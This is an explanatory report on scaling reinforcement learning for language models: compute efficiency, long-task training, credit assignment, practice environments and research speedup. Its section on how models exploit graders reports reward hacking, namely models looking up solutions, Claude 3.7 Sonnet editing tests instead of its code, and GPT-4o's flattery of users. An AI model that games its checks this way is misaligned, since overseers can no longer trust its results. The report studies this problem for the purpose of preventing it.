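The capabilities index scores in the previous section rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with no change in pretraining. RL can produce such a gain directly, by improving a model's performance at a fixed length of reasoning, or indirectly, by teaching it to use a longer chain of thought well.

Ord separates the effect of RL training from the effect of longer reasoning by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model it was probably built from. The RL-trained model did somewhat better at the same length of reasoning, and much better when it could use chains about 30 times as long. Those longer chains also cost about 30 times as much per use.

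In a discussion of his essay, Ord put RL's direct share of the gains at 20%. He assumed that a developer would increase inference compute 100 times for every 10-fold increase in RL compute. With the AIME slopes, inference then adds 60 points and RL adds 15 of the total 75. The 20% comes from this simple model, and no experiment has measured it. A developer couldn't skip RL and keep the other 80%, because the model needs RL to use the longer chains well.

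One commenter objected that extra reasoning eventually stops helping, and that RL raises the level at which this happens. GPT-5 with an enormous inference budget is clearly better than GPT-4 with the same budget. The commenter also asked whether Grok 4 without its RL stage could match the finished model if it ran for 100 times as long. Ord agreed that RL makes longer chains of reasoning useful and said most of its benefit came from this. If the commenter is right, inference can replace RL only up to a point. Beyond that point, a developer needs more RL to improve the model, no matter how much RL compute it takes to match a given increase in inference.

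*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* has some evidence on this from open models. Its researchers at the University of California, Berkeley compared models before and after RL, using both the success rate on a single attempt and the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. The second measure shows roughly what a model can do with a great deal of inference. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is

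1 − (1 − p)^N

In mathematics, RL usually raised the single-attempt score and lowered the 1,024-attempt score. Suppose a test has two problems, which the original model solves 50% and 1% of the time. With 1,024 attempts, it almost certainly solves both. If RL changes the rates to 90% and 0%, the average single-attempt score rises from 25.5% to 45%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem, however many attempts it gets.

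RL had the opposite effect on BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely got right. The single-attempt score rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the 1,024-attempt score from 34% to 51%. So RL sometimes raises the limit of what inference can achieve. RL also reduced the average number of distinct strategies in the model's answers to a question, from 3.24 to 2.66 across 240 questions. However, about 13% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 attempts at that question.

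These results bear only indirectly on the dispute about Grok 4. Trying 1,024 times is useful only if someone can recognise the right answer, and separate attempts can't build on each other as the steps in one long chain of reasoning can.

### How much can a model learn from one score?

Ord attributes RL's inefficiency to how little information it provides (*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, GPT-4 predicted each token from about 100,000 possibilities, so learning the right one provided at most about 16 bits of information. Late in pretraining, the model can already guess most tokens fairly well, so each one provides closer to 3 bits.

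In RL with a pass-or-fail check, each attempt provides at most one bit of information, however long it is. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and 23,000 in a later one. Long agent tasks take even more. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task, input and output combined, and Ord guesses that around a million of those were output.

| Training | Output tokens per signal | Information per token |
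|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 1 | about 3 bits |
| RL on long maths problems | over 10,000 | under 0.0001 bits |
| RL on agent tasks of about 1.5 hours | about 1 million | under 0.000001 bits |

An attempt provides a full bit only if the model is equally likely to pass or fail. With a pass rate of p, the information is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result carries an average of 0.47 bits of information at a 90% pass rate and 0.08 bits at 99%. Raising reliability from good to excellent could therefore take a particularly large amount of compute, because the model passes most of its practice tasks and learns little from each pass.

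The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that they treat all information as equally valuable. Knowing whether a program works is worth more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Partial credit could also provide more than one bit per attempt. And RL clearly works much better than one would expect from the ratios alone, since o3 improved noticeably on o1 with only a tiny amount of extra information by this measure.

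Ord's best guess is that RL teaches narrow skills in great depth, while pretraining teaches a little about almost everything. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. The Berkeley experiments give mixed support to Ord's view. Maths training reliably improved maths, but on many other tasks it had opposite effects on the Qwen and Gemma models.

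Another commenter pointed out a gap in the argument. If RL always provides 10,000 times less information than pretraining, the curve moves to the right on a logarithmic axis, but its slope stays the same. The slope would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training went on. Ord conceded that his explanation didn't quite predict the right shape, and suggested that longer attempts could explain the loss of efficiency.

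In R1's training, the length of an attempt grew roughly linearly with the number of training steps. If the tenth step uses ten times as much compute as the first, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If each tenfold increase in steps improves the model by the same amount, RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for a given improvement as it would with attempts of constant length.

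That would account for part of the difference between RL and pretraining. Ord's figures imply that matching the gain from 100 times the pretraining compute takes a million times the RL compute, which is three times as many orders of magnitude. The commenter guessed that the real multiple was between 1.5 and 2, so the same gain would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times the RL compute. A developer could also narrow the gap by keeping attempts shorter, though that is harder when the aim is to train on long tasks.

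### The ScaleRL experiments

Ord had to rely on charts from a single company. Researchers at Meta and several universities ran their own tests for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They mainly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems, and held back 1,000 of these to measure progress. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each held-back problem 16 times.

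They fitted the results with the S-shaped curve from the first section, here with A for the ceiling:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after RL compute C. It starts at R₀ and rises toward a ceiling, A, which holds only while the model and training problems stay the same. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

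Suppose the model starts at 25%, with a ceiling of 61%, a Cmid of 4,000 GPU-hours and a B of 2. (The researchers estimated the ceiling for their best recipe, and the other numbers are illustrative.) After 16,000 GPU-hours, (Cmid/C)^B is (1/4)², or 1/16. The model has then made 1 / (1 + 1/16), or 94%, of its possible 36-point gain, so it scores 59%.

The table compares this recipe with a slower one that has a ceiling of 70% and a Cmid of 8,000 GPU-hours.

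| GPU-hours | Fast recipe, ceiling 61% | Slow recipe, ceiling 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27% | 26% |
| 4,000 | 43% | 34% |
| 16,000 | 59% | 61% |
| 64,000 | 61% | 69% |

A developer that stopped testing at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the worse recipe for a large run. The researchers found several real cases in which a method that looked better early on fell behind with more compute.

Their own recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing methods. The next table shows how some of the design choices affected the ceiling and the speed.

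| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Rose from 52% to 61% when added to a basic recipe | – |
| A different rule for turning scores into parameter updates (CISPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher when added to a basic recipe | Faster, with a B of 2.01 instead of 1.77 in the full recipe |
| Generating new attempts while the model is still training on earlier ones (PipelineRL) | About the same | Much faster |
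| Allowing attempts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| More problems per training step | Higher | Slower at first |
| A much larger model | Much higher | Beat the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute |

Three repeated runs suggest a margin of error of about 2 points for the ceiling, and the gain from more precise arithmetic is much larger than that. But the gain depends on the rest of the recipe. When the researchers removed one component at a time from the full recipe, the ceiling hardly changed in most cases. Even more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped the larger one. A developer with a good recipe may therefore gain mostly speed from further adjustments of this kind.

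The larger model's result matters for Ord's argument because he compares RL and pretraining as separate uses of compute. If better-pretrained models gain more from RL, the recovery in pretraining since early 2026 could also increase the capability gained from each unit of RL compute.

ScaleRL's curves are much steeper than OpenAI's. With a B of 2, a model goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain with four times the compute. Ord's figure of 10,000 times would correspond to a B of only about 0.3, assuming a ceiling of 100%. But ScaleRL trains one model repeatedly on the same problems, so the model makes most of its possible gain quickly and then levels off well short of 100%. OpenAI's shallower line kept rising over a much wider range of compute, so the difference in steepness doesn't show that Meta's method is thousands of times more efficient.

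### How far ahead do the curves predict?

The ScaleRL researchers made their predictions before the runs were complete. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and extrapolated it to 100,000, about as many as DeepSeek used for the RL stage of R1-Zero on older chips. For the larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 45,000. Both runs stayed close to the predicted curve. Such predictions help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but even the second, which extrapolated further relative to its starting point, covers less than a factor of three in compute.

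Two papers from October 2026 tested how far such predictions hold elsewhere. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, from researchers at Berkeley, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 maths problems, and a second version on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Each training step used 512 problems with 16 attempts at each. The paper fitted the S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

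The two formulas were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line. The one trained on maths and code began to level off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. The predictions were good for maths tests and for the average across all tests, but less reliable for coding and planning, where individual scores varied more.

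The researchers also suggest why both formulas work. In their model of RL, an AI system first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and training mainly makes it pick valid strategies more often. A straight line and an S-shaped curve both approximate a limited stretch of this process closely, with an error below 1% while the probability of picking a valid strategy changes by up to 30 percentage points. A good fit over a short range therefore gives little reason to trust either formula at much higher compute.

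*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested predictions over a much wider range of compute, but in video games. The researchers trained small neural networks to play Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a game of exploration and survival. They fitted scaling laws to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP and tested them on runs of 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. The largest runs used about 1/60,000 of the compute in DeepSeek-R1's RL stage.

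Game points were a poor measure for prediction because they don't rise steadily as a player learns. The researchers instead compared every pair of trained agents on the same game levels, counted the higher score as a win, and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute raised Elo by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, so an agent with ten times the compute of another would beat it about four times out of five.

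| | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Starpilot, 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Craftax, 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Starpilot, 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax, 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2,267 | 2,186 |

The errors at 10¹⁸ FLOP were small, with one prediction too high and the other too low. At 10¹⁹, both predictions were about 80 points too high, so the agents did only as well as the law predicted for slightly less than half the compute. That is a fairly small error for a hundredfold extrapolation, though it may be an early sign that the curve is flattening.

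The researchers also predicted the best model size, measured by the computation per game frame. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the prediction was 31% too large for Starpilot and 3% too large for Craftax. In Craftax, however, a smaller model temporarily overtook a larger one as compute increased. At that stage the agents were learning to enter a dungeon but giving up fighting enemies, and because they were replacing one skill with another, a bigger network helped less. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law can cover every RL environment.

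Companies published little data on RL scaling in 2026. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* cites Meta's April announcement of Muse Spark, in which Meta reported that scores on the training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. OpenAI's earlier charts show the same shape. But training scores can rise without an equal gain on new problems. And if later steps use longer attempts, each of those steps takes more compute, so the trend would look different plotted against compute.

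### How well does Ord's argument hold up?

OpenAI's original o1 charts had no numbers on their compute axes, so Ord's reading of them could have been badly wrong. OpenAI has since released a version with relative numbers, and Ord reports that it confirms the hundredfold range. The o3 chart's axis is unexplained, so readings of it are less certain. None of the charts gives absolute amounts of compute, which would help show how much room was left before parity.

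Another weakness is that both RL curves use AIME and come from one company. AIME suits RL unusually well, since every answer is a whole number that a program can check. Comparisons on other tests help only a little. Comparing o1 with o3 supports the exchange rate, but comparing o3 with GPT-5 can't confirm it, because Ord infers GPT-5's RL compute from the size of the improvement. He also argues that no rival is likely to have much better scaling, because other companies' models perform about as well as OpenAI's. But a company with a steeper curve could have reached the same performance with less RL compute.

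The slopes might also be misleading because scores can't go above 100%, and the last few points are often the hardest. One way to check is to convert the percentages to odds of success, so that 80% becomes 4 to 1. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16. On that scale, extending the o1 line implies that this gain takes about 11,000 times as much RL compute, and extending the o3 line implies 4,500 times as much. Ord's estimate of 10,000 holds up reasonably well, so the ceiling on scores probably doesn't explain why RL looks less efficient than inference.

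Better methods are a stronger reason to expect more from RL than Ord does. His charts describe the methods OpenAI used in 2024 and early 2025, and ScaleRL shows that changing the training recipe can alter both how steeply performance rises with compute and where it levels off. A commenter on his essay argued that RL compute was so cheap at first that developers scaled it up faster than their supply of good training problems. As compute becomes the bigger expense, they will probably spend more on problems, which could bring the slope closer to that of pretraining. Ord accepted several of the commenter's points about what explains the slope, but he still expects RL on its own to contribute little to future benchmark gains.

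Another commenter questioned whether the exchange rate between RL and pretraining matters so much, since RL can teach some skills that ordinary text can't. A company might then use most of its compute for RL even if pretraining would improve general ability with less. Someone who wants the invoicing software from the first section won't get much use from a model that predicts text better but never learns to test its own code.

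Maths scores could also seem to level off while models become able to complete much longer tasks. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes. It solves 90% of ten-step maths problems and completes half of 69-step tasks. If RL raises its accuracy to 99.9% per step, its maths score rises by only 9 points, to 99%, but it can complete half of the tasks with about 690 steps, a tenfold increase in time horizon.

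Very little data exists on whether this happens. METR's 50% horizon rose from 2 hours for o3 to 3.6 hours for GPT-5. Ord supposes that GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3. If so, the tenfold increase in RL compute came with slightly less than one doubling of the horizon, which doesn't suggest a large hidden gain. But the uncertainty intervals for the two models overlap, and OpenAI surely changed more than the amount of RL.

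Progress since the essay doesn't settle the question either. METR's highest measurement is now more than four times GPT-5's, so progress did not halt immediately, but Ord had allowed for another jump or two. Pretraining also sped up in the same period, and the companies haven't disclosed RL's share of compute, so nobody outside them can tell how much of the progress RL produced.

In later comments, Ord noted that GPT-5.6 Sol can process about a million tokens at once, after which it has to continue from a compressed summary of its earlier work. He guesses that extra reasoning helps somewhat less beyond that point, which the published curves wouldn't show because they stop earlier. He also expects benchmarks to overstate what RL has achieved more generally, since developers train models mostly on skills that a program can check and that they consider important enough to train heavily.

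## What does RL on long tasks need besides compute?

RL on long tasks needs practice tasks that the model sometimes completes, graders that it can't easily fool, and a way to tell which of its thousands of steps helped. All of these become harder to provide as tasks get longer. Researchers have found partial remedies for most of these problems, but have tested them mainly on small models and on tasks much shorter than a working day.

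### A ten-minute task and a forty-hour task

Suppose a developer has $720,000 of compute for RL and can spend it on ten-minute tasks or on forty-hour ones. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) price compute at $15 per million tokens, xAI's price for Grok 4's output. They add that an attempt at a problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, uses about 20,000 tokens on average.

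The table uses that figure for the ten-minute task and assumes that token use grows in proportion to task length. It also assumes that the AI generates 100 tokens a second, makes 64 attempts at each task, and has a 50% time horizon of four hours. As in Ord's simple model, the AI's risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute.

| | Ten-minute task | Forty-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 4.8 million |
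| Time per attempt | 3 minutes | 13 hours |
| Cost per attempt | $0.30 | $72 |
| Attempts for $720,000 | 2.4 million | 10,000 |
| Different tasks, at 64 attempts each | 37,500 | 156 |
| Success rate | 97% | 0.1% |
| Successful attempts | 2.3 million | 10 |
| Tasks with both passes and failures | about 31,600 | about 9 |

The forty-hour task allows 240 times fewer attempts, but about 240,000 times fewer successes. Tasks with mixed results matter because a common RL method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task with each other. If every attempt fails, or every attempt passes, the model learns nothing from that task. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, give the chance of a mixed result as

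1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the success rate of a single attempt and n is the number of attempts. For the forty-hour task, this is only 6%.

Real success rates probably fall more slowly than this as tasks get longer. With a curve as flat as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, the same model would complete 20% of forty-hour tasks. The developer would get 2,000 successes, and nearly every task would have both successful and failed attempts. But the model would still practise on only 156 different tasks, which may be too few to teach it a general skill.

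RL on long tasks also requires waiting for results. Patel and AJ (2025) point out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that each round of training takes longer when the tasks do. If a task's result depends on a biology experiment or a manufacturing process, more chips won't make it arrive sooner.

### Which steps deserve the credit?

Suppose one attempt in 64 at replacing the invoicing software succeeds. GRPO gives each attempt an "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages what the model did:

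advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +7.9, and each failure gets about −0.13. In the standard version, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Training therefore encourages everything in the successful attempt, including wrong turns the agent later undid, and discourages everything in the failures, including any good work.

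*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) calculates how quickly the learning signal weakens as tasks get longer. If a task has n sub-problems and the model solves each with probability p, the ratio of signal to random noise is proportional to p^(n/2). Averaging over k attempts reduces the noise only by a factor of √k, so the number of attempts needed grows as 1/pⁿ. At p = 0.9, a task with 50 sub-problems needs about 68 times as many attempts as one with 10.

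A developer can respond by making more attempts at each task. Pu and colleagues tried this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate everyday apps over dozens of turns. Earlier researchers had dropped its hardest tasks because training on them seemed to do harm, which Pu and colleagues attribute to too few attempts. At a 5% success rate, 8 attempts have a 34% chance of including both successes and failures, and 32 attempts have an 81% chance. Pu and colleagues kept the hard tasks, made more attempts at each, and trained the model using only the final score, while keeping it from drifting too far from its starting point. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained more than 50 points and reached 86.9% on the standard test, the top of the public leaderboard in February 2026.

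That is good evidence that a single final score can be enough for tasks with dozens of turns. But relying on one gets expensive when success is very rare. At the 0.1% success rate in the table, an 80% chance of a mixed result takes about 1,650 attempts, which cost nearly $120,000 for one forty-hour task.

The alternative is to score intermediate steps. Fu and colleagues start from a reference solution and list its intermediate results. After each segment of an attempt, a second AI model counts how many of these results the attempt has reached, and the segment's reward is the increase in that count. An attempt that reaches the right answer by another route gets full credit, so the model being trained gains nothing by collecting intermediate results instead of finishing.

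They tested this on synthetic maths problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The table shows success rates after training.

| Training signal | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| Final answer only | 68% | 8% | 9% |
| An AI judge checks the logic of each segment | 33% | 8% | 8% |
| Progress through a reference solution, by segment | 65% | 42% | 19% |

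Step scores made no useful difference on the shortest problems but helped a lot on the longer ones. Checking the logic of each segment did not help, probably because an argument can be logically correct without getting closer to a solution. The benefit was less clear on real competition maths. In one comparison on the 2025 AIME, a larger model scored 51% before training, 54% after training with step scores and 56% after ordinary RL. The method also needs a reference solution, so someone must already have completed a month-long project before the method can be used on it.

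Step scores can be misleading even when the judge makes no mistakes. A good decision on day two may look bad because the agent made an unrelated error on day four. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of a step's score when the variation in results seems to come mostly from what happened later. This consistently beat the alternatives on simulated household chores, online shopping and simple science experiments. For tasks that the model almost never completes, *TRCA* (2026) scores each action on its immediate effect, such as whether it was valid and produced useful evidence.

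### Starting with shorter tasks

A developer can also train on short tasks first and move to longer ones as the model improves. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues did this in *h1* (2025) by chaining primary-school maths problems, so that the answer to one became a number in the next. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, scoring only the final answer.

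Before training, the model solved 83% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 69% of two-problem chains and 57% of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35% and 20%. Keeping track of earlier results seems to be a separate skill, and training on single problems barely taught it, since the score on two-problem chains rose only to 39%. The gradual curriculum raised that score to 59%.

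Training only on five-problem chains did not improve performance on long chains, because the model rarely succeeded. Mixing all the lengths from the start did not improve it either. Lengthening the chains gradually worked because each stage raised the model's success rate on the next enough for it to learn. After training on chains of up to three problems, for example, the model solved 16% of four-problem chains instead of 7%.

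The same approach could in principle take a model from tasks that last hours to tasks that last weeks, but the experiment is far from showing that. Its longest chains had only five easy problems each, and even the fully trained model solved only 10% of those chains.

### Slow attempts and limited context

In the simplest form of RL, the developer waits for every attempt in a batch to finish before updating the model, so a few slow attempts leave most of the chips idle. On maths and database problems, *TIDE* (2026) found that idle chips wasted up to 30% of GPU-hours, and that idle and poorly used chips together wasted 17% to 40%. Dropping the slow attempts would save time, but *DORA* (2026) warns that they are especially useful for training.

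Asynchronous RL avoids the wait by using separate chips for generating attempts and for training. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a system in which the training chips take whichever attempts have finished while the other chips keep generating. The drawback is that attempts go out of date, because the model may be updated many times during a 13-hour attempt. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that accepting older attempts slows learning early in training. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes excluding only the tokens that are too old and keeping the rest of a long attempt.

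Recovering all of a 40% loss would allow about 1.7 times as many attempts. That is a worthwhile gain, but it offsets little of the 240-fold difference in length between the ten-minute and forty-hour tasks.

Long attempts can also exceed the amount of text a model can process at once. With a limit of a million tokens, an agent would have to stop at least four times during an attempt of 4.8 million tokens, each time writing a summary and continuing from it. If a summary leaves out something the accounts department said on the first day, the agent may not discover the problem until the end. *CompactionRL* (2026) therefore makes writing summaries part of RL and finds that success depends on their quality.

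This creates another credit problem, since the effect of an early summary depends on everything the agent does afterwards. *RECAP* (2026) proposes a separate learning signal for each summary. *Self-Credit* (2026) uses the summaries to help assign credit for other steps. The model cites steps as critical. Training then compares the cited steps in successful and failed attempts and gives more weight to those that seem to matter. *Self-Credit* outperformed the strongest competing methods on difficult search and research tasks. These tasks are closer to office work than primary-school maths is, but a grader can still check the answers.

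### Who builds the practice tasks?

However good the training method is, a model needs tasks to practise on. Barber and Denain collected answers for Epoch AI from 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build RL environments. An environment contains the actions a model can take and the setting for them, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a company's code. A task adds an instruction, such as to fix a bug, and a grader, which might run a set of tests.

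An environment for the invoicing project would need the old software, realistic accounts, and simulated staff who change their requirements in week two. Its grader would have to recognise many different good solutions.

Specialised start-ups build many RL environments, and so do older data companies that recruit experts to write and label training examples. AI companies also make their own, partly to keep their priorities secret. Software companies can help because they know their products, but some don't want AI agents using their sites, and Amazon has blocked most agents from its own.

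Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A few complex software tasks cost $20,000, and a good copy of a product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, which is small next to the $19 billion OpenAI was expected to spend on research compute in 2026.

Managing experts and checking their work is hard as the number of tasks grows, according to the people Barber and Denain interviewed, though experts are fairly easy to find and money is not the main constraint. Tasks also have to be the right difficulty for the model. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. The forty-hour task in the example, with a success rate of 0.1%, would be much too hard, and the ten-minute task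 would be too easy.

Erdil and two colleagues argue that developers should pay more for each task, because a poor task wastes the compute spent on it. They expected attempts to reach 500,000 tokens within about a year. At that length and 64 attempts, a task would use $480 of compute per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. For the forty-hour task, the same calculation gives about $23,000. They concluded that companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, somewhat more than Barber and Denain's usual range. Erdil and both colleagues work or worked for Mechanize, a start-up that sells training environments, so they had a commercial interest in that conclusion.

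### Mechanize's "GPT-3 moment"

Mechanize's best-known argument is that RL will become much more general once developers train on a wide enough variety of tasks. Before GPT-3, developers usually had to retrain a language model for each new job. GPT-3 had learned from so much varied text that it could often do a new job after seeing a few examples. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect a similar shift in RL once training covers thousands of diverse environments.

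Barnett and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1, which trained on about 600,000 maths problems, to estimate how much practice this would take. At five minutes per problem, a person would need about six years of continuous work to do them all. Scaling R1's RL stage up a thousandfold would cost roughly as much as pretraining a leading model, and would require about 6,000 years of tasks if the number of attempts per task stayed the same. They round this to 10,000 years and think only the order of magnitude is likely to be right.

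Ten thousand years of continuous work is about 88 million hours, or 2.2 million forty-hour tasks. These would cost $4.4 billion at $2,000 each, or $44 billion at $20,000 each. Ten-minute tasks would each be cheaper to write, but a developer would need more than 500 million of them to cover the same time.

Barnett and colleagues' solution is "replication training". A developer gives the model a detailed description of what an existing program does and asks it to write a new program that behaves identically. The developer can grade the result by comparing it with the original, and plenty of software is available to copy. A large program could take a person months to reproduce, so the model would also get practice at staying accurate and recovering from mistakes over a long project.

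Replication training would suit part of the invoicing project, since the new software has to do many things the old software did, but it wouldn't teach the model to find out what the accounts department wants changed. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that exact copying is an unusual kind of software work and that good tests take a lot of effort to write. They also doubt that replication training would be enough to automate all labour, because a model could become an excellent programmer without learning to manage or plan outside software.

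### How models exploit graders

Barber and Denain's interviewees named reward hacking as one of their main concerns. One described models searching online for the solution, or looking in a code repository for later versions that already contained the bug fix. Patel and AJ report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests instead of its own code. In an older experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for raising the red block's bottom face, but the arm turned the block upside down instead.

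Cheating is especially damaging when honest success is rare. If a model completes a forty-hour task honestly in 0.1% of attempts and cheats successfully in 1%, about ten of every eleven passes are cheats, so RL mostly teaches it to cheat. Longer tasks also tend to give an agent more files, tools and time for finding a loophole.

Anthropic greatly reduced reward hacking in Claude 4 by improving its environments, making the scoring clearer and monitoring the model, according to Patel and AJ. Barber and Denain say models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, although their interviewees still considered preventing it a top priority.

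For work without a checkable answer, developers often have another AI model grade the work against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. OpenAI used such graders for part of the training of Deep Research, its tool for writing research reports. OpenAI also had more than 260 doctors write rubrics for a test of medical answers. These graders can make RL possible in many more fields, but their scores depend on how their instructions are written. When Fu and colleagues rewrote their grader's instructions, the rank correlation between its scores and the chance of eventual success was 0.86, compared with 0.77 with a standard rubric.

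Human judgement doesn't guarantee a good reward either. Patel and AJ attribute GPT-4o's tendency to flatter its users partly to RL on user preferences. A model trained on the accounts department's first impressions could likewise learn to produce software that looks good in a demonstration.

### Does practice on short tasks carry over?

If skills transfer well, developers can train mostly on cheap, short tasks and get long-task ability without building millions of long ones.

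There is some evidence that they do. Motwani and colleagues' curriculum of chained primary-school problems also improved performance on much harder maths by up to a factor of two. Fu and colleagues trained a model on very hard maths problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens per attempt, then tested it with 16,000. It did at least as well as a model trained with 8,000, apparently because the 8,000-token model had learned to guess early to finish in time. OpenAI's o3 is good at working out where a photograph was taken, a skill that, according to Patel and AJ, OpenAI had not explicitly trained.

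Other results are less encouraging. In Motwani and colleagues' experiment, practice on single problems helped little with chains of the same problems, even though that is about the smallest possible step from short tasks to long ones. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that adding coding problems to maths training improved coding but not performance in every other area. It suggests this is because RL makes a model favour the strategies that worked in training. That helps on a new task if the same strategies work there, and hurts if the task needs a strategy that training has made less likely. A programmer who had only practised on problems with complete instructions might similarly get out of the habit of asking questions.

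People who build environments seem to expect limited transfer from one kind of task to another. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities, and demand has been moving towards office software and longer tasks. Patel and AJ expect companies to run RL in hundreds of specialised fields, which would be unnecessary if training in a few were enough. An essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative predicts that RL will produce fewer unexpected abilities than pretraining did, so progress on the tasks developers choose will be a weaker guide to their models' other abilities.

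Barnett and colleagues would reply that transfer is poor because the tasks used so far are too narrow, just as language models were narrow before GPT-3. That could be right, but the small experiments can't test it, because none comes close to 10,000 years of varied tasks. They also don't test whether a large model that has practised on short, checkable tasks can then handle weeks of loosely specified work. Redwood Research estimates that AI systems can handle far longer software tasks when the results are easy to check, which suggests that transfer to messier work is at best partial. If transfer remains partial, how soon AI can replace the invoicing software will depend partly on how quickly companies can build realistic practice projects, however much compute they have.

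## Can AI-assisted research make up for expensive RL?

AI-assisted research can probably make up for part of the cost. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR thinks most of the acceleration comes from researchers using AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If that is right, better methods can replace much of the growth lost once RL becomes expensive. But the estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the public version.

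### How better methods replace compute

A developer that can't afford ten times as much RL compute can try to get more out of the compute it has. Its researchers might find a training recipe whose performance levels off at a higher point, write practice tasks of the right difficulty, or keep chips from sitting idle while slow attempts finish. Much of this work is writing code, running experiments and interpreting results, which AI agents can already help with. If their help brings improvements sooner, progress can continue even though RL compute remains expensive.

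If a capabilities index rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, its growth is

points per year = b × (g_compute + g_methods)

where b is the number of points gained per order of magnitude, and the two growth rates are in orders of magnitude per year. Fourfold annual growth in physical compute adds 0.60, and Epoch AI's estimate of threefold annual progress in methods adds 0.48, for a total of 1.08.

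If AI doubles the pace of progress in methods while compute keeps growing at the same rate, the total rises to 1.56 and the index climbs only 1.4 times as fast. For the index to climb 1.9 times as fast, as METR found at Anthropic, methods would have to improve three times as fast as before, or about 28-fold a year. The required speedup is 2.7 times with Redwood's higher estimate of past progress in methods and almost four times with Patel and Han's lower one.

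That is a very large change for one year. METR says a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on compute, so other inputs would have to grow a great deal to cause one.

### Why faster researchers don't speed up progress by as much

Researchers usually have to train models to test a new method, and that takes chips. Suppose a project lasts ten days, with six spent on planning, coding and analysis and four spent waiting for training runs. An AI assistant that makes the planning, coding and analysis 12 times as fast shortens the project to four and a half days, making it 2.2 times as fast overall. Even an infinitely fast assistant couldn't shorten it to less than four days. The team could run more projects at once, but it would need more chips.

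Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that AI makes researchers about 1.6 times as productive. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Benjamin Todd calculated that this gain would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times, because progress also needs compute. He adds that, by Anthropic's own estimate, even a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace.

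A simple formula fits both estimates:

speed-up in progress = (gain in researchers' productivity)^0.39

The exponent follows from Todd's figures of 1.6 and 1.2.

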